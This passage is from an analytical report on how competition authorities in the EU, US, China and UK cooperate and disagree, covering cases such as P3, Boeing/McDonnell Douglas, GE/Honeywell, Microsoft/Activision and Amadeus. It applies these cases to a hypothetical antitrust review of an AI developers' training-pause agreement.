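The Ministry (MOFCOM) reviewed P3 under China's merger law because the lines planned to integrate their operations more closely than in an ordinary shipping alliance, where each company operates its own ships and a committee coordinates the routes. P3 would have had a joint network centre, set up as an English partnership, to manage all the ships from day to day. It could have cancelled sailings and disposed of unused space, and the lines would have pooled the costs of each voyage. MOFCOM (2014) called this a "compact association", different in nature from earlier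 alliances.

The Ministry then looked at how such an association would affect the Asia–Europe route. Maersk had 20.6% of capacity there, MSC 15.2% and CMA CGM 10.9%. They were the three largest carriers, with 46.7% between them. The Ministry used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. The three lines contribute about 770 points to the index when counted separately and about 2,180 when counted as one company. By the Ministry's calculation, the index for the whole route would have risen from about 890 to about 2,240, taking the market from fairly fragmented to highly concentrated. The Ministry expected this to make entry harder for new competitors and to harm customers, who had little bargaining power.

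The three authorities were partly judging different things, because P3 was much stronger on one route than on the others:

| Route | P3's share | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia–Europe | 46.7% | No jurisdiction | No investigation | Reason for the prohibition |
| Asia–North America | 23% | Allowed | Not a European route | Market relatively fragmented |
| Europe–North America | 23% | Allowed | No investigation | No Chinese ports involved |

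The real disagreement was therefore between Beijing and Brussels, which both had authority over the Asia–Europe route, where P3 was strongest. The Americans did not really disagree with the Chinese. FMC commissioner William Doyle (2014), in *Commissioner Doyle on P3 Final Decision*, pointed out that his agency had no power over that route and had taken no decision on it. He thought China had applied a market share limit of 30%. The Ministry's announcement contains no such limit, but 30% was the ceiling for the EU's automatic exemption for shipping consortia, and P3 was well above it on capacity.

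Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2014) suggested that China was readier to act when the interests of Chinese companies were at stake, including competitors of the merging parties. China had blocked only one other deal in almost six years under its competition law. The Ministry's reasoning gives this theory some support, because it worried that P3 would put pressure on smaller shipping lines and force ports to lower their charges, neither of which necessarily harms customers. Still, the decision is defensible even if the Ministry was also considering the interests of China's own shipping lines, because many competition authorities would be concerned if the three largest companies on a route combined almost half its capacity under one management.

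The companies stopped work on P3 the same day, according to Maersk's *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014). The next day, the US Federal Maritime Commission confirmed in its *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014) that its permission would remain in effect unless the companies withdrew the agreement.

### Divisible and indivisible agreements

An agreement is *divisible* if the companies can drop or change the part that one authority dislikes and still get most of the benefit of the rest. The transatlantic airline alliance is divisible by route, because authorities can examine each route as a separate market and the airlines can run each one on separate terms. For example, British Airways could hand over slots for Boston flights without changing its flights to Los Angeles. When authorities disagreed about how much protection passengers needed,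 the airlines could follow the strictest terms on each route and keep the rest of the alliance in place.

The companies could not in practice split P3 by route. China's objection concerned the Asia–Europe service, and the Atlantic service did not call at Chinese ports. In theory the companies might have kept the Atlantic and Pacific services, but they had designed one fleet under one network centre, and they had most to pool on Asia–Europe. They could not run that service without Chinese ports, so they could not ignore the Ministry. With an agreement like this, the strictest authority whose market the companies cannot leave determines whether it goes ahead anywhere. Worldwide mergers and worldwide limits on AI training have the same weakness.

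How easily an agreement can be divided depends partly on its design, and the parties may have good reasons to make it hard to divide. The early US immunities often excluded particular routes, but the Department later removed many of these exclusions, including United and Lufthansa's for Frankfurt. Partners that share revenue across a whole network find it awkward to compete on one route and cooperate on others, because they have to keep prices and plans for that route separate and they lose some of the savings. The 2010 remedy was easier to accept because it relied on slots and didn't change the alliance's internal arrangements. Companies that expect authorities to disagree can reduce the risk by making their agreement easier to divide from the start, even if that makes it somewhat awkward to run.

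After China's refusal, Maersk and MSC announced a ten-year vessel-sharing agreement called 2M in July 2014, without CMA CGM and without a jointly owned network centre. The two lines had 35.8% of Asia–Europe capacity, according to figures from China's Ministry of Commerce. The service began in January 2015, and China did not prohibit it. CMA CGM formed a separate alliance whose partners included the state-owned China Shipping.

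## The 1991 EU–US agreement and the mergers that tested it

In September 1991 the US government and the European Commission signed an agreement on how to handle cases in which their competition officials might disagree. Each side must warn the other, listen to it and consider its interests, but neither has to give way. The agreement probably helped to settle a dispute over Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but General Electric's purchase of Honeywell failed despite it four years later. In 2023 American, EU and British authorities disagreed over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and by then the agreement no longer covered Britain.

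### What each side promised

The agreement has eleven short articles, and the US Department of Justice publishes the full text. Article I states the agreement's purpose, to reduce the number and impact of differences in enforcement, and names the authorities it covers: the Commission, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC. The agreement does not cover state attorneys general, the competition authorities of EU member states, private plaintiffs or the US Transportation Department, which grants airlines antitrust immunity.

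Article II requires each side to notify the other when its enforcement may affect the other's important interests. One example it gives is a case about conduct that the other side is believed to have "required, encouraged or approved". That wording would cover most kinds of official permission, so the Commission would ordinarily have to notify the US if it investigated a safety agreement that had received a favourable business review letter. In merger cases, notice is due at fixed stages of the review. In other cases, it is due once it is clear that the other side's interests are involved, and early enough for its views to be considered before the authority issues formal charges or a final decision.

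Notification became routine. In 1997 the European Commission notified US authorities of 42 cases, and they notified it of 36, according to the Commission's *Commission Report to the Council and the European Parliament* (1998). About two-thirds of these cases were mergers.

Under Article III, officials meet at least twice a year and pass on significant evidence that the other side could use. Article IV lets them coordinate investigations of related conduct. For example, the authorities have searched companies on both sides of the Atlantic at the same time so that nobody could destroy documents after hearing of a search elsewhere. This matters to developers who see cooperation between authorities as a source of restraint, because it also makes enforcement easier.

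Article V deals with positive comity, on which the two sides concluded a fuller agreement in 1998.

Article VI, on avoiding conflicts, contains the agreement's rules on negative comity. Article VII supports it by requiring each side to consult promptly when asked, if necessary through the heads of the authorities. Each side must also be ready to explain how it applied the agreement's principles to the case, which is the closest the agreement comes to holding an authority to account.

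Article VIII protects confidential information. In letters accompanying the agreement, the European side stated that the Commission may not give US authorities a company's business secrets without the supplier's consent. A developer that told the Commission about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model could therefore stop it from sharing that information with them. But the developer might do better to consent, because the authorities may never find out why they disagree if they cannot discuss the evidence.

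Article IX leaves all existing law unchanged. The last two articles concern communications and termination, which takes 60 days' notice from either side.

### The negative comity factors

Each side must consider the other's important interests when it decides whether to open a case, how wide to make it and what remedy or penalty to seek. It has to do so only within its own law and as far as its own important interests allow. Article VI adds that a government's interests normally appear in earlier laws, decisions or policy statements, and that an investigation usually threatens them less than a prohibition or a penalty does. If enforcement may harm the other side's interests, the two sides must consider six factors, along with anything else that seems relevant:

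- how much of the conduct takes place in the enforcing side's territory, compared with the other side's
- whether the companies meant to affect customers, suppliers or competitors in the enforcing side's territory
- how strongly the conduct affects the enforcing side's interests, compared with the other side's
- whether enforcement would support or defeat anyone's reasonable expectations
- how far enforcement conflicts with the other side's laws or declared economic policies
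- how it might affect the other side's own action against the same companies, including any judgments or undertakings

Like the *Timberlane* factors, these factors have no fixed weights. But official permission can count under this list, as it did not in *Hartford Fire*. The fifth factor covers a declared policy even if no law compels companies to follow it, and the fourth could help companies that had relied on an official's assurance.

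However, the companies cannot enforce any of this, and there is no arbitrator. An authority complies with the agreement if it considers the other side's interests, even if it then rejects them.

The reference to earlier policy would matter for a safety agreement. A government that first called a pause important after the Commission had opened a case would have a weak claim that the Commission should hold back. Washington's claim would have been even weaker in late 2026, because the administration had called the request for an exemption "moat-digging". The Commission could therefore have treated action against a slowdown as consistent with American policy.

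### France's challenge and the 1995 approval

France asked the European Court of Justice to annul the agreement in December 1991, with support from Spain and the Netherlands. It argued that the Commission could negotiate treaties but that only the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could conclude them. The Commission replied that the agreement was merely an administrative arrangement, and that if the Commission failed to keep its side, the Americans could end the agreement but would have no legal claim against the Community.

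In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission on both points. It held that the agreement was a binding international agreement and that the Community could be liable for a breach. It also held that the Commission's power to decide competition cases did not include a power to make treaties about them, so it declared the Commission's act of concluding the agreement void.

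The Council and the Commission remedied this by approving the agreement together. The *Decision of the Council and the Commission of 10 April 1995* (1995) applied it from the original date of signature, and the agreement's commitments stayed the same.

The agreement therefore has a firmer legal status than the Commission had claimed, but it mostly requires each side only to consider the other's interests. Article IX leaves American law unchanged, so a defendant in a case like *Buist* could not use the agreement to have a private lawsuit dismissed.

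### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In December 1996 Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas for about $14 billion. The two companies and Europe's Airbus were then the only makers of large passenger jets. Neither Boeing nor McDonnell Douglas built aircraft in Europe, but European airlines were expected to make up almost 30% of demand over the next ten years, so the Commission had reason to examine the merger.

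The FTC closed its investigation on 1 July 1997 without asking for changes, over one commissioner's dissent. Almost all of the roughly forty airlines that gave evidence said that McDonnell Douglas's civil business, Douglas Aircraft, had hardly any prospect of future sales. On that view, the merger removed a competitor that no longer affected prices. In its closing statement, the FTC denied that it was protecting a "national champion" and said it had no power to approve a harmful merger for the sake of American trade.

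The Commission's analysis is in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997). It agreed that Douglas was no longer a real force on its own, but EU law also required it to ask whether the merger would strengthen a company that was already dominant. It had three main concerns:

- Boeing's share of outstanding orders would rise from 64% to 70%. Its share of aircraft already in service would rise from 60% to 84%, and airlines tend to buy aircraft that match the ones they have.
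- McDonnell Douglas's large military business would give Boeing more publicly funded research to use in civil aircraft, and more power over suppliers it shared with Airbus.
- Boeing had recently persuaded American, Delta and Continental to buy only its jets for 20 years. The merger would make it easier to win more contracts of this kind.

The Commission's decision suggests that it and the FTC differed less on the facts, and more on the law, than the legal scholar Eleanor Fox thought. In *Antitrust Regulation Across National Borders* (1998), she wrote that they had apparently disagreed about whether Douglas still mattered. The FTC more or less ended its inquiry into civil aircraft when it found Douglas too weak to influence prices. The Commission went on to ask what Boeing could do with Douglas's customers, patents and engineers.

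A panel of member states' antitrust experts recommended prohibiting the merger. The Commission could not physically stop two American companies from merging, but it could fine them up to 10% of their turnover, or almost 3 billion ECU. It could also have penalised European airlines that dealt with Boeing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Tries to Put Brakes on EU-U.S. Feud*.

The authorities used the 1991 agreement throughout. Under Article II, the Commission sent seven notifications about the merger and the FTC sent six. On 26 June the Commission used Article VI to ask the FTC to consider Europe's interest in competition in civil aircraft. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, promised the same day that it would, and five days later the FTC cleared the merger.

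On 13 July the US Defense and Justice Departments invoked Articles VI and VII for the US government. They told the Commission that a prohibition could harm US defence interests. They also argued against making Boeing sell Douglas, because a buyer would probably fail to keep it operating as an aircraft maker, and American jobs would be lost. A buyer that only serviced existing aircraft would have a strong incentive to overcharge for spare parts.

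American politicians were less restrained. Harrison (1997) reported in *Clinton warns of Boeing trade war* that President Bill Clinton said he was concerned about Europe's apparent reasons for objecting and hinted at retaliation, but warned both sides not to talk themselves into a trade war. The Senate unanimously condemned the Commission's threat. The U.S. House of Representatives called disapproval an "unwarranted and unprecedented interference" in an American transaction in *H. Res. 191* (1997). Officials were reportedly considering tariffs on European aircraft and limits on flights to France.

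Boeing improved its offer on 22 July, the day before the Commission was due to vote. The Commission agreed in principle the next day and gave formal approval on 30 July. Boeing promised:

- not to enforce the three exclusive contracts, and to sign no more until August 2007 unless a rival had offered one first
- to keep Douglas in a separate company for ten years, and not to use spare parts or servicing to push Douglas's customers towards Boeing
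- to license patents from government-funded work to other aircraft makers, and to report each year on its publicly funded research
- not to press suppliers to refuse work from competitors or give them worse service

### What the agreement changed

The Commission wrote that it had taken the American concerns into account as far as EU law allowed. It dropped its objections about fighter aircraft, confined its remedies to the civil business and did not ask Boeing to sell Douglas. These were the points the Americans had raised on 13 July, so Article VI at first seems to have worked well.

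But the Commission had other reasons for each concession. It had not established that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position in defence, and it had found no buyer for Douglas. It might well have reached the same result without the American letter. The letter probably made it easier for the Commission to drop weak objections, which is useful but falls short of deferring to another country on an important point.

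The exclusive contracts mattered more. The Commission estimated that they tied up 13% of the aircraft orders still open to competition over the next 20 years. But American officials did not much mind losing what the Commission was asking for on this issue. Although the contracts were between American companies, the Commission's summary of the letter of 13 July contains no defence of them. The FTC had called them "potentially troubling" and promised to monitor them. According to the Commission's 1998 report, the FTC had become more critical of them as its investigation progressed, and consultations had led each authority to take more account of the other's concerns.

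It is hard to say how much the threats contributed. They may have made the Commission more willing to accept promises about conduct, but they also made any concession look like giving in to pressure. Fox thought both authorities had applied their laws in good faith and that politicians should have stayed out of it. Debra Valentine, then the FTC's general counsel, also credited contacts between officials with producing a solution that satisfied Europe's main concerns without harming American competition.

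Fox made another point that applies equally to AI. The FTC's decision to close its investigation had no legal effect, so airlines could still have sued Boeing in an American court, and the Commission had no American approval to override. In her view, when one country permits what another forbids, there is a tension but not a true conflict. The courts took the same position in *Wood Pulp* and *Hartford Fire*.

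### GE and Honeywell

General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell in October 2000 for more than $40 billion. GE made large jet engines, and Honeywell made smaller engines and avionics, the electronic systems pilots use to fly and navigate. On 2 May 2001 the US Justice Department agreed to the merger if the companies sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and let a new company service some of Honeywell's small engines, according to the department's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell* (2001).

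The Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July. It had never before blocked a merger of two American companies that the US government had approved, as RFE/RL noted.

The best-known disagreement was about *bundling*, or selling different products together at a discount. Suppose an airline pays $10 million for engines from GE and $2 million for avionics from one of Honeywell's competitors. The merged company offers both for $11 million. The airline saves $1 million, but the competitor has to halve its price to keep the order, because it has no engines to discount.

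American officials saw the lower price as the result competition is supposed to produce. The Commission feared that if competitors kept losing orders, they would have less money for research and might eventually leave the market, allowing the merged company to raise its prices. Arnold & Porter's *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell* (2002) calls this theory "foreclosure through packaged offers" and considers it the core of the Commission's case. The Commission also worried that GE's aircraft-leasing business could favour planes fitted with the group's own equipment.

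Charles James, who ran the Antitrust Division, replied that antitrust laws "protect competition, not competitors", and his deputy repeated the remark in *GE-Honeywell* (Majoras, 2001). The slogan is a little unfair to the Commission, which thought that customers would eventually suffer. But the American objection had merit, because the discount would come first and the harm depended on several later events that might never happen.

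The courts took more than four years to review the prohibition, and the companies had long abandoned the merger by then. In December 2005 the Court of First Instance found that the Commission had made serious errors about bundling and about the effects of combining Honeywell's products with GE's engines and leasing business. According to Agence Europe's *Court upholds prohibition of General Electric's acquisition of Honeywell* (2005), it still upheld the prohibition because the merger would have created or strengthened dominant positions in three narrower markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets, and small gas turbines for ships.

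Both sides could claim some vindication. Goodman, a competition lawyer, observed that the ruling made it harder for the Commission to block a merger on the theory the Americans had attacked. But the court upheld the prohibition because of conventional overlaps, which the Justice Department had not thought required a remedy. The two authorities had therefore disagreed about ordinary competition between similar products as well as economic theory.

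The 1991 agreement could do little to resolve the disagreement over GE/Honeywell. Staff at the two authorities had been in contact throughout, so a lack of information does not explain the result. In Boeing, the US government had identified particular interests, such as defence, that the Commission could protect by narrowing its case. In GE/Honeywell, the Americans mainly argued that the Commission was wrong about competition, and Article VI does not require one authority to accept the other's economic analysis. In 2002 the authorities published best practices for merger reviews, which encourage the authorities to align their timetables and encourage companies to let them share confidential evidence. These practices help officials notice a disagreement while the companies still have time to offer a remedy.

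### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed to pay $68.7 billion for Activision Blizzard, which publishes the *Call of Duty* games. All three authorities worried that Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from competitors, but they acted on that worry in different ways:

| Authority | First position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Sued in December 2022 to block the deal | A federal judge refused to halt it in July 2023, an appeals court agreed in May 2025, and the FTC then dropped its case |
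| European Commission | Approved the deal in May 2023, subject to commitments | The commitments apply for ten years |
| CMA | Prohibited the deal in April 2023 | Approved a restructured deal in October 2023 |

The Commission and the CMA were both concerned about cloud gaming, in which players stream games that run on a distant server. The CMA estimated that Microsoft already had 60% to 70% of this young market worldwide. To satisfy the Commission, Microsoft promised free ten-year licences that would let European customers use any cloud service to stream any Activision game they had bought.

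The CMA had rejected a similar offer three weeks earlier. It thought the licences would not suit services with other business models, such as subscriptions to a library of games, or services that did not run on Windows. It also did not want to supervise Microsoft's conduct for ten years in a market that was changing quickly. The Commission thought such licences would leave customers better off, because Activision had not previously licensed its games to cloud services. Both positions are reasonable, but the CMA would rather change who controlled the games than set rules for Microsoft's conduct.

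After the American judge ruled for Microsoft in July, the CMA's prohibition was the main remaining obstacle. Microsoft had appealed, but it also proposed a different deal. Before buying Activision, it would transfer the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to Ubisoft, a French games publisher. The rights covered all Activision's existing PC and console games and any it released over the next 15 years. Ubisoft could license them to any cloud service, and Microsoft would need a licence from Ubisoft to stream the games on its own. Within the European Economic Area, Microsoft kept the rights so it could honour its promises to the Commission, and Ubisoft received a non-exclusive licence.

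The CMA confirmed its prohibition of the original deal in August and reviewed the new one as a separate transaction. It obtained further commitments so that it could enforce the terms of the sale to Ubisoft, and approved the new deal on 13 October 2023. Microsoft completed the purchase the same day.

Under the British remedy, Microsoft gave up exclusive streaming rights for American players too, although an American judge had found no reason to stop the original deal. As with the P3 shipping network, the strictest authority whose market the companies would not leave set the terms. Unlike the shipping lines, Microsoft could give up the rights that worried the CMA and keep almost everything else it wanted from the purchase.

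### From mergers to safety agreements

Companies must notify the authorities of large mergers, usually cannot complete them while a review is under way, and receive a decision by a deadline. The Commission decided both Boeing and GE/Honeywell within about five months of notification. Because the timetable was set in advance, the American government knew when to write its letter and Boeing when to make its best offer.

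A safety agreement has no such timetable. Companies no longer notify their agreements under Article 101, so the Commission may learn of a pause from the news. It could open a case months later and take years to decide it. The test agreement would have expired long before then, leaving the authorities to argue about fines. Developers who want the governments to consult in time would have to approach both authorities before starting the pause and agree to let them share information.

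The legal starting point is also less favourable, because authorities assume that most mergers are harmless and have to show why a particular one is not. They are much more suspicious when competitors agree to limit output. The disagreement about bundling in GE/Honeywell is very unlikely to recur in a case about a pause, because slower development does not give customers a discount. US and EU authorities would be more likely to disagree about whether safety can count as a benefit at all.

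Competition authorities might also disagree about how to treat products that do not yet exist. When the Swiss drug companies Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz merged, the Commission and the FTC both examined research into gene therapy for tumours. The Commission thought any harm to competition was too speculative to justify action. According to Valentine, the FTC made the companies license their technology to a competitor so that rival research could continue. A training pause would raise a similar question, because the main loss to customers would be models that nobody had yet built.

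In one respect, a pause is easier for an authority to tolerate than a merger. Valentine pointed out that an authority cannot safely leave a merger to its counterpart and step in later if customers turn out to be unprotected, because by then the companies have combined their assets. Four developers that pause for six months remain separate companies, so the Commission could let the pause begin, watch what they exchanged and intervene if they started discussing prices or release dates. Customers would not get back the months they had lost, but competition could resume.

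The Boeing case suggests how a government should argue for that kind of restraint. The Defense Department could say which interest was at risk and which remedies would damage it, and the Commission could respond by narrowing its case. For a safety agreement, a security agency might explain that developers need to exchange findings about a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. It might then ask the Commission to leave that exchange alone, even if the Commission objected to the limit on training. A general appeal to AI safety would give the Commission much less guidance on how to narrow its case.

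A government would also have to overcome the suspicion that it was protecting its own companies. In 1997 many Americans thought the Commission was defending Airbus, and many Europeans thought Washington was defending Boeing. If the Commission acted against four American developers while France's Mistral stayed outside their agreement, each side could just as easily explain the other's behaviour as protectionism.

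## The 1998 agreement and the Amadeus referral

The 1991 EU–US agreement let each side ask the other for help under positive comity, and a 1998 agreement set out a procedure, including when the side asking should suspend its own case. Before the 1998 agreement, the US Justice Department had already made what appears to be the only formal request, about airline reservation systems in Europe. Positive comity offers little to an authority that objects to a safety agreement its counterpart has approved, because the counterpart can enforce only its own law.

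### How a request works

The text of the 1998 agreement is in the FTC's *United States and European Communities Agreement on "Positive Comity" in Antitrust Enforcement*. Only the Commission, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC can make or receive a request. A company that thinks it is a victim must persuade one of them to make the request.

The asking authority must satisfy the other that there is reason to believe two things:

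- Anticompetitive conduct is taking place in the other's territory, at least in substantial part, and is harming the asking side's interests. Harm to its exporters and investors counts, as well as harm to competition in its own market.
- The conduct is illegal under the competition law of the place where it occurs.

It does not have to show that the conduct breaks its own law, or that it has opened a case of its own.

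If it has opened one, it will "normally" defer or suspend that case when three conditions hold. The first concerns who suffers. Either the conduct has no direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable impact on the asking side's consumers, or it takes place mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at it. The second is that the other side's law can probably provide a full investigation and an adequate remedy. The third is that the other authority agrees to do several things in return:

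- put enough staff and money into the investigation, and follow up sources that the asking authority suggests
- report on its progress and on any change of plan
- do its best to obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months, unless the two agree on a different period
- consider the asking authority's views before it settles, imposes a remedy or closes the case

An authority that continues its own case when all three conditions hold has to explain why. It can also defer when some of them are missing. After deferring, it can start or resume its own case at any time, as long as it promptly gives the other authority its reasons. It does not have to wait for the six months to pass or show that the other authority has failed.

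The condition about consumers addresses an old grievance. The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign conduct that harms only American exporters, while the EU has never formally claimed equivalent jurisdiction. According to the OECD competition committee's *CLP Report on Positive Comity* (1999), Karel Van Miert, then the EU's competition commissioner, gave this imbalance as one of the main reasons for negotiating the agreement. The Justice Department would now normally leave a case to Brussels if European companies shut out an American exporter without harming American consumers.

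The 1998 agreement leaves out mergers. Parisi (1999), who was the FTC's counsel for European competition affairs, explained in *Enforcement Cooperation Among Antitrust Authorities* that merger laws on both sides set strict deadlines and leave authorities little discretion to wait for each other. The 1998 agreement does cover ordinary agreements between competitors, such as a pause in AI training.

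### Sabre's complaint about Amadeus

In the 1990s, travel agents booked most flights through computer reservation systems, and airlines owned several of the largest. Amadeus, the dominant system in Europe, belonged to Lufthansa, Air France and Iberia. Its American rival, Sabre, belonged largely to American Airlines. A travel agent in Paris had little use for a system that lacked Air France's latest fares, so the owners of Amadeus could weaken Sabre by withholding information from it.

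Sabre complained to the Justice Department that the three airlines sent it many fares late, refused it some promotional and negotiated fares, and denied it certain ticketing functions, all of which they gave to Amadeus. After a preliminary investigation, the Department formally asked the Commission in January 1997 to look into the matter, and sent it an outline of its concerns and a summary of its findings. The Department kept the request secret until 28 April to protect the investigation, according to its *Justice Department Asks European Communities to Investigate Possible Anticompetitive Conduct* (1997).

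Joel Klein, then head of the Antitrust Division, said the Commission was in the best position to investigate because the conduct had occurred in Europe and consumers there would be the main victims. The two sides wrote a similar test for deferral into their agreement the following year. The Department continued to investigate whether similar conduct was keeping American systems out of several South American countries.

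The European Commission opened a formal procedure against Air France in March 1999 to examine whether the airline had favoured Amadeus over Sabre (Aviation Week's *SEC Opens Procedure Against Air France Over CRS Dispute*). That September, Amadeus announced that the Commission had found no infringement by Amadeus and planned to close that part of the case after 28 months (Hospitality Net's *European Commission Rejects American Airlines / Sabre Complaint Against Amadeus*, 1999).

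Air France then reached an agreement with Sabre. It accepted a code of good behaviour under which it would offer Sabre and other reservation systems terms equivalent to those it gave Amadeus. The European Commission (2000) closed the investigation on 25 July 2000 and described the case as the first it had begun at the Justice Department's request.

### Three and a half years

The case took 42 months from request to closure. The six-month target did not apply, because the Department had made its request under the 1991 agreement, which has no timetable. While the case was pending, a press article carried by European Sources Online reported that it was souring transatlantic relations and undermining Van Miert's efforts to promote cooperation between competition authorities.

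The Commission was probably just slow, rather than neglectful of a case that mattered mostly to Americans. In a parallel case, Sabre had complained directly to the Commission in January 1997 about Lufthansa, under a separate EU code of conduct for reservation systems. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 July 1999* (1999) found that Lufthansa had broken the code by indirectly tying travel agents' incentives to the use of Amadeus's German system. The Commission took two and a half years to reach that decision, in a case no foreign government had asked it to pursue.

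Sabre's direct complaint also makes it hard to tell how much the American request achieved. Sabre was already in touch with the Commission and might have persuaded it to examine Air France too, even without the request. The Justice Department's support presumably helped, since its preliminary findings showed that there was more to the complaint than a competitor's grievance.

Sabre gained equal treatment from Air France, though late in a fast-changing business. Agence Europe's *The Commission decides to close its investigation into the computerized reservation system* (2000) mentioned that American Airlines had recently separated from Sabre by the time the case closed. Travel agents who used Sabre gained better access to Air France's fares. Air France only had to make promises about its future conduct. The Commission kept control of a case about European airlines in Europe, which it much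 preferred to having American officials apply American law there.

The Justice Department got a respectable result with little effort. It avoided a dispute over documents in Europe, where France had a blocking statute, and it got a remedy that an American court might have struggled to enforce. In return, it gave up control over the pace and terms of settlement. That is a reasonable trade when the main victims are foreign consumers and a domestic exporter. An authority would find it much harder to accept if the delay were harming millions of its own citizens.

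### Why authorities rarely ask

Amadeus was the only formal request under the 1991 agreement when the OECD reviewed positive comity in 1999. Parisi still reported no other when he updated his article in August 2010, twelve years after the 1998 agreement, although officials had handled several other matters informally.

Other countries have not used positive comity much either. In a 2019 survey of competition authorities, 86% of those that answered the question had never made a positive comity request, and half of the other 14% had done so only within the EU. 20% had received a request. The figures come from OECD/ICN (2021), a joint report by the OECD and the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities. They do not show how many cases were involved, because they count authorities rather than requests.

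A 1954 treaty between the United States and West Germany already let either government ask the other to act against harmful business practices. According to the OECD, a German competition official said in 1968 that this arrangement had had little practical effect.

Officials mostly say that requests are rare because they can talk to each other without them. The OECD gives the example of A.C. Nielsen, an American market research company. The Justice Department was investigating whether Nielsen offered customers better terms in countries where it was strong if they also used it in countries where it faced competition. Most of the conduct had taken place in Europe, so the two authorities decided that the Commission should lead. Nielsen made formal promises to the Commission, and the Department closed its case in December 1996. Neither authority made a positive comity request, so the case was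 not strictly positive comity, but it reached much the same result as Amadeus less formally.

This explanation is convincing for cases like Nielsen, in which both authorities object to the conduct and only have to decide which of them should act. It does not explain why they so seldom step aside for each other. Tritell and Parisi (2012), who had both worked on international cooperation at the FTC, acknowledged in *The EC-US Cooperation Agreement* that such cases are rare. They wrote mainly about mergers, but some of their reasons apply more widely. Conditions often differ between markets, so a remedy that works in Europe may not help Americans. Even when the market is worldwide, there may be no obvious country to take the lead. And an authority whose consumers suffer less than those elsewhere would still find it legally and politically awkward to rely on a foreign agency to protect them.

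The authority that receives a request has its own reasons for reluctance. Investigators it assigns to a case for foreigners' benefit can't work on cases at home. The OECD thought authorities would accept this only as part of a long-term exchange of favours. Limits on sharing confidential evidence make the work harder, because they usually apply even to the investigation that the other authority requested.

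Private and state lawsuits make deferral less valuable to the companies under investigation. The 1998 agreement doesn't bind American customers or state attorneys general, so if the Justice Department suspended a case against European companies, they could still sue those companies while the Commission investigated. Victims also have less need for the procedure, because they can often complain to the foreign authority themselves, as Sabre did.

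The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, saw another weakness in 1998. It complained that authorities were under no real pressure to make requests when they could apply their own law abroad. The OECD replied that parties tend to honour such agreements without being forced to, because each wants the other's help in future. It conceded that authorities had hardly used positive comity, but thought the growth of global markets might change that. The chamber's view has so far held up better than the OECD's.

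In 1996 the Commission proposed stronger obligations under World Trade Organization rules. An authority that received a request would have had to investigate within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal, which a review body could have examined. The Commission had dropped the idea by 1999, citing the lack of experience with voluntary requests. A binding rule would have helped only where the conduct was already illegal in the country that received the request.

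### When the other authority has nothing to enforce

The requirement that the conduct be illegal where it occurs rules out most disputes in which countries' policies differ. The OECD called positive comity "inherently inapplicable" to conduct that the requested country's law allows, and gave export cartels as the main example. When the Commission pursued the American wood pulp exporters for fixing their European prices together, it had to act under its own law. Even if the 1998 agreement had existed then, the Commission could not have asked Washington to stop the exporters, because Congress had exempted them.

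The same obstacle could arise without any special exemption. If American developers agreed to keep a new model out of Europe, the Commission would have good reason to ask the Justice Department to investigate, since the companies, the documents and the meetings would all be in the United States. But the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 probably puts such an agreement beyond the Sherman Act, so the Justice Department might have no case to bring, even if it wanted to help European customers.

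An approved safety agreement runs into this limit more directly, though much depends on the form of the approval:

- **Antitrust immunity.** The conduct is lawful in the United States, so a request from the Commission fails at the outset.
- **A business review letter.** The Commission could still make a request, but it would be asking the Justice Department to reverse its own recent assessment and would need new facts to have much hope. It could also ask the FTC, which did not write the letter.
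- **An exception under Article 101.** If the agreement meets the four conditions, the Commission would have nothing to enforce at the Justice Department's request. Informal guidance that the conditions are probably met is weaker, but the Commission would be reluctant to contradict it.

A refusal does not protect the companies. If the Justice Department turned the Commission down, the Commission could immediately open its own case under Article 101, and the Department could do the same under the Sherman Act if the Commission refused its request. Under the OECD's principles, the authority that refused could still object to the other's investigation. The United States could therefore decline to act against a pause it had approved, and then invoke negative comity to ask the Commission not to act either, though the Commission could reject that request.

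A request is more likely to succeed when companies go beyond what an authority has approved. Suppose Congress exempted the exchange of findings about dangerous capabilities, and the developers also used their meetings to fix subscription prices. The price-fixing would be illegal on both sides of the Atlantic, but American officials could collect the evidence more easily, so the Commission might well ask them to investigate. It would probably not suspend its own case, though, because European subscribers would also be paying the higher prices and it would want to impose its own fine.

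## The OECD, the ICN and the United Kingdom's separate arrangements

The two EU–US agreements stopped covering Britain when it left the EU, and they never covered most of the countries where AI developers sell. Two international bodies fill part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends how competition authorities should treat each other, and the International Competition Network (ICN) brings their officials together. These bodies mainly affect how soon authorities learn that they disagree and how much evidence they can share, and neither body can decide whether a safety agreement is lawful.

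### The OECD recommendations

OECD governments adopted their first recommendation on the subject in 1967, when American antitrust cases against foreign companies, especially shipping lines, were provoking diplomatic protests. They recommended that a country tell another when an investigation affected the other's important interests. A second recommendation in 1973 added consultation and an offer of conciliation. The 1979 version combined the two, and the Commission consulted Washington under it in *Wood Pulp*. Governments revised it in 1986 and 1995. None of these texts is legally binding, though the OECD expects governments that accept a recommendation to follow it.

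The current version dates from September 2014. Suppose the Commission investigated a training pause that the US government had approved. The Commission should notify Washington, because another government's approval of the conduct is a possible reason for notice under the text. Washington could then send its views or ask for a consultation. The Commission should consider those views sympathetically, including any suggested alternative for achieving its aim, but it would remain free to decide. If American officials were investigating too, the authorities should try to align their timetables, compare their analyses and avoid contradictory remedies.

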